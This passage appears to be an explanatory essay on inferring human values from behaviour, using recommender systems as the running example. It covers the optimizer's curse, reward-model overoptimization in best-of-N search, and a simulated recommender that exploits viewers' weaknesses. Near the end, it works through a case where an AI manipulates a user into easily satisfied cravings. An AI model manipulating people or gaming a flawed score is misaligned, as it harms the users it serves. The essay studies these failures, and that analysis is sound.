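Early recommenders often aimed to maximise clicks, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe how companies such as Yahoo and Facebook then began to measure how long people stayed on a page. Stray and colleagues warn that maximising time spent in an app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Throughout, the recommenders could have accurately predicted what people would click on and how long they would stay.

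We can't correct for this by discounting engagement by a fixed amount. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want. In the model, some people spend a long time on a platform and get very little from it. A change that raises engagement can make people happier or less happy, depending on which features of the content it alters.

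Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem goes deeper than a poor choice of measure. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each outcome to that person, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

An AI that watches someone sees only π. Suppose the restaurant offers Cai cake or fruit every evening, and Cai always takes the cake. At least three explanations are consistent with this behavior.

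| Cai's values | How Cai chooses | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cake 1, fruit 0 | Takes whatever is worth most | Cake |
| Cake 0, fruit 1 | Takes whatever is worth least | Cake |
| Both 0 | Takes cake out of habit | Cake |

The second account reverses both the values and the planner of the first. These reversals cancel out in every situation, so we can't tell the two accounts apart by watching Cai for longer. More generally, for any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

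Choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. Suppose we measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the reversed account is about as simple as the original, because it needs only two extra minus signs. They also argue informally that the habit account may even be simpler than the true one. A true account of a person would have to include every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An AI could therefore predict everything Cai will ever do and still be unable to determine whether to serve cake or fruit.

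Yet people judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Nobody would seriously suggest that Cai hates cake and always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing.

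Recommender designers can use such assumptions too. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of what they watched in the past month, giving them time to reflect, and asking how happy they are with it. This assumes that a calm, informed judgement is a better guide to someone's values than a click. That seems right, and many people say they watch more television than they later endorse. But more ratings can't prove the assumption, because giving a rating is also behaviour and may not reflect what someone values. For example, someone might defend a month of bad television out of pride.

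Better questions can help when people don't know enough about their options. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) considers people who find it hard to learn about what they are choosing, so their choices reveal little about their preferences. It proposes adding betting to standard ways of asking people what something is worth to them. In theory, this restores the link between choices and preferences in some applications but not in others.

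There may also be no single target to predict. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues list about thirty values that matter for recommenders, from privacy and entertainment to tradition and environmental sustainability. Some of these values conflict. For example, if people can say anything they like on a social network, others may feel threatened.

Predicted reactions can still be evidence about values, as long as the designers state which reactions count and why. For an unprecedented outcome, the designers also need an assumption about how old preferences should extend to new situations. Gorman and Armstrong list this among the normative assumptions an AI would need, and say the full list would be too complex to write out by hand.

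### Picking whatever scores highest

A recommender ranks the items in a catalogue. A capable AI could consider far more options, including ones it designs itself, and pick the one with the highest predicted value. It is likely to have overestimated that option's value.

Suppose there are 1,000 options, all truly worth 0, and the predictions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are right on average, but the best-looking option will appear to be worth about 3.2. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, as they might for unfamiliar options, it will appear to be worth about 9.7. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The online article *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's smallest example, in which the best-looking of three worthless options appears to be worth 0.85.

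The size of the errors matters more than the number of options. Searching a million options instead of 1,000 raises the expected largest error only from 3.2 to about 4.9 times the typical error. But a wide search tends to find the options with the largest errors. If 990 of the 1,000 options are familiar, with typical errors of 1, and ten are unfamiliar, with typical errors of 3, one of those ten will rank first about three times in four.

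Searching can still be useful. Real options differ in value, and some of the best-looking ones look good because they are good. The table adds a case in which the true values also vary, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Size of errors | All options worth 0: best one appears worth | Its true value | Options vary: best one appears worth | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
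| 1 | 3.2 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 0 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

When the options vary, the one with the highest estimate is disappointing but still better than a random pick. To remove the disappointment, Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what we would have expected beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Here that means halving an estimate with an error of 1 and dividing an estimate with an error of 3 by ten. An unfamiliar option that appears to be worth 10 then ranks below a familiar one that appears to be worth 3. But this adjustment requires knowing how large the errors are, and we have no past errors to measure for an unprecedented option.

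Recommenders have this problem as well. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) studies systems that choose which advertisements to bid for. In its example, two advertisements each have a true click rate of 0.5, and the system predicts 0.6 or 0.4 for each at random. The higher prediction is 0.6 three times in four, so the predicted click rate of the selected advertisement averages 0.55. On real data, the predictions for selected advertisements were consistently off by more than 3%. Fan and colleagues note that the predictions are harder to correct when the candidates include kinds of advertisement that nobody has been shown before.

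*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that the penalty used to keep a model's weights small can bias its predictions about rare cases while barely affecting its overall accuracy. A system that searches for the highest prediction can then favor those rare cases. In the restaurant example, the penalty gave bitterness a weight of zero because nobody had tasted it. A kitchen that looked for the sweetest recipe, however bitter, could therefore end up with one that everyone hates.

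### What happens when AI systems search harder

We can measure the damage with reward models. In a method called best-of-N, a chatbot writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If the questions have known answers, we can check whether a larger N makes the returned answers more accurate.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried this with values of N up to 512. They also tested a remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the score of an unfamiliar answer:

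adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ |P(x, y) − T(x, y)|²

r is the reward model's score for answer y to question x, and T is the reward model's internal representation of that answer. P is a second network that learned to predict T from typical answers, so its errors are large when an answer is unusual. λ sets the size of the penalty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at 512.

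| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

Searching harder with the reward model alone made the answers worse on all three tests. The penalty largely fixed this on school mathematics, which supplied the examples for training P. On BigBench-Hard, the least similar test, the system did best when it picked the most typical answer without using the reward model. Picking the most typical answer is sensible when typical answers are fairly good, but it is little help in choosing between unprecedented outcomes, because all of them are unfamiliar and the penalty contains no information about which ones are good.

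These experiments used a small chatbot from 2024, and the pattern isn't universal. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each question. The highest-scoring eighth of the answers were worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. Using one of those reward models, Starling-7B, to pick answers lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random.

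Their mathematics explains why the results differ. When N is 64, half of the chosen answers come from roughly the top 1% of scores, so a reward model's accuracy on the other 99% matters much less. If the errors are normal and the same size for every answer, considering more options always helps. If a few errors are enormous, the benefit eventually disappears. If the errors are larger for bad options, searching can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose 500 options are worth 1 and another 500 are worth −1, with normal errors whose standard deviations are 1 and 3 respectively. The best-looking good option will appear to be worth about 4, but the best-looking bad one will appear to be worth about 8, so the system will almost always choose a bad one.

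*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a similar case with only five possible outputs. As the search on a flawed score widens, the true reward first rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10.

Gui and colleagues report reassuring results for searches of up to 32 answers, but they point out that no set of answers can show what would happen in a search larger than the set, which is the case that matters for a very capable AI.

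More human feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on how much true value a system can gain by optimising against learned preferences:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is how much the true values of responses vary, K is how far training may move the system from its starting behaviour, M is the number of comparisons people have made, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. If K isn't the limiting factor and p is 1, increasing M from 300,000 to 300 million raises the ceiling by only about 23%.

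The theory assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the data, as in matrix factorization. A model that uses attributes might do better, but when the researchers trained real reward models, which use the text of each response, a curve of the same shape fitted the results very well. In those experiments, a large reward model stood in for the people.

Developers can also collect new feedback on the options that a search turns up. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining on new human feedback slows the damage, though each round helps less than the one before. A recommender gets this feedback every day, but for an unprecedented outcome we would need it before the outcome happened.

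The rule for testing recommenders still applies. A system's accuracy on typical options is poor evidence of its accuracy on the option a search selects, so we should test the system on its own top choices and search less widely where it fails those tests.

### Options that change the person

In the restaurant, Cai's taste for sweetness is 3 whatever Cai eats. Real people change, and sometimes the option itself changes them.

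The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem prominent in the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* describes two kinds of change. Someone who tastes durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time learns what it is like and how much they value it. Someone who becomes a parent learns this too, but may also come to care about different things. Paul calls an experience transformative if it brings both kinds of change, and argues that nobody can choose one rationally in the usual way, because we can't know beforehand how much we will value it and our values may be different by the time we find out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes, Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already argued in 2006 that big decisions fall outside the usual standards of rationality because they tend to transform the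 person who makes them.

The first half of the problem resembles cold start. Some philosophers and psychologists argue that a person can decide rationally by asking people who have already had the experience, which resembles collaborative filtering. Paul (2019) answers that such reports leave out what the experience is like. We can tell a blind man that green will be his favourite colour if an operation gives him sight, but he still won't know what seeing green is like.

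That may matter a great deal to the man, but a recommender needs only the rating. It can predict that Cai will enjoy durian without any information about how durian tastes. Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* also argues that we can adapt decision theory to Paul's examples, for instance by treating the unknown value as another uncertainty, as we did when Cai was deciding whether to try dish D. This half of Paul's argument is therefore less of a threat to prediction than to a person's own deliberation. But we still need evidence to set the probabilities, and nobody can report on an outcome that has never happened.

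The second half is harder, because better predictions don't solve it. Suppose an option would change Cai's values. Cai today rates life after the change at 3 and life without it at 6. The changed Cai would rate the new life at 9, while an unchanged Cai would still rate the old one at 6. Pettigrew has proposed treating such a choice as a social dilemma between present and future selves. If the later self gets a share w of the weight, the change is worth

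3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w

which is more than 6 only if w is above one half. An AI could predict every one of these ratings perfectly and still not know what w should be. If it counted only the later ratings, it would favour whatever change made people easiest to please.

Recommenders could change tastes in the same way, but there is little evidence that they do. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment at Netflix that randomly assigned people to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted programmes. An experiment like this can measure how recommendations affect what people choose, but it can't show that their tastes have changed, since people may watch what is easiest to find.

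*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) followed people for longer. Their engagement with a platform stayed higher after a temporary campaign intended to promote social good had ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from how people responded to the campaign and changed what it showed them. People can therefore behave differently for a long time without any change in their tastes. To test whether tastes had changed, a platform could hold its recommendations fixed and see whether people's choices still differed.

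An option may change people in ways that lead them to approve of it later, so a system should also record what they thought beforehand. This precaution hardly matters for most songs and dishes, where a later rating is good evidence. It matters more when an option can change people more.

### Learning people's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong built a simulated recommender to study how a system could exploit people. Each day it picks one of 1,000 new videos for the same person, and it succeeds if the person watches to the end. Every video has five features related to people's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five related to their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each person has five preferences and five weaknesses to match. The probability that the person finishes a video is

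exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the person's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the person's weaknesses. The value of watching is 10 − 100Δ_R², compared with 0 for doing something else. The tricks therefore make people watch but give them nothing.

Two invented videos show how this works.

| | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance of finishing it | Value of watching it |
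|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1: suits the person's tastes | 0.05 | 0.75 | 45% | +5 |
| Video 2: suits the person's weaknesses | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

A system built to get the video watched picks the second. In the simulation, a system that knew everything about the person succeeded about 77% of the time but left people worse off, with an average value of about −2.4. A system that always chose the video the person would most enjoy succeeded only about 46% of the time but had an average value of about +3. A system that started with no information about the person at first succeeded less than 40% of the time.

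The researchers also tested two systems that each started with half of the information, one given people's preferences and the other given their weaknesses. They were equally good at getting people to watch, but the second did more harm. A system given only people's preferences has to offer them some of what they value to get their attention, while a system given only their weaknesses can get the same attention and offer little in return. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI is more dangerous with information about people's irrationalities than with information about their values.

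This is true early in the simulation, but as the systems learned more about each person, they all converged on the behaviour of the one that had complete information. The system that started with information about people's preferences became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses. In this model, a system's objective matters more in the long run than its initial information. The negative values also depend on how good an alternative to watching videos the researchers assumed people had. The simulation shows how exploitation could work but doesn't measure how common it is on real platforms.

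Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that an AI can't work out people's values from their behaviour without assumptions about their mistakes. Learning more about those mistakes helps the AI correct for them, but also helps it exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong would therefore prefer an AI to learn values directly, though that still requires the right normative assumptions.

Even an AI whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences could have a reason to manipulate them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that is almost sure a person's present values are the real ones, but gives a small probability to the real ones being whatever values the person would have after manipulation. Suppose that probability is 1%, and serving a user named Cai normally is worth 10. Making Cai crave something very easy to supply would be worth 9 by Cai's present values and 200 by the new ones. The expected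 value of manipulation is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200, or about 10.9, which is more than 10, so the AI manipulates Cai.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest detecting when an AI has overridden someone's preferences by checking whether it has led that person to act against their own reward function. But we would need to know the reward function first. The test also counts an AI as overriding someone's preferences if the AI merely fails to make that person perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition doesn't yet include an idea of mental integrity.

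People can resist a recommender to some extent. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models someone who trains an algorithm by refusing to open tempting content. Suppose gossip videos hold a person's attention for ten minutes and documentaries for five, but they value documentaries more. If the person opens whatever appears, the algorithm will recommend gossip. It will switch to documentaries only if the person opens gossip less than half as often. The person can change the recommendations, but only by realising what the algorithm is doing and repeatedly turning down tempting videos. Both would be harder with a system that understood people better than they understood themselves.

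### Learning from harm that has already happened

The best argument for the comparison is that recommender engineers have met these problems in practice and made some progress on them. In 2021, Stray and colleagues found a common pattern in which designers notice and define a harm such as clickbait, train a model to recognise it from examples labelled by people, and then adjust the recommendations to reduce it. Recommenders that use these models reduce clickbait more than those that rely only on simple measures such as time spent on a page.

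*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a system that can recommend several items at once. The system can discover what a person values, with little loss of engagement, by adding some risky items that the person might love to a list of popular ones.

Developers of more capable AI could use both methods and should expect some of the same benefits. But Stray and colleagues call the current approach reactive. Designers often act only once a harm is widespread, a new measure can take months or years to build, and designers attend to the problems they happen to see. This approach fails when an outcome can't be undone, because we would need to prevent the harm before seeing any example of it.
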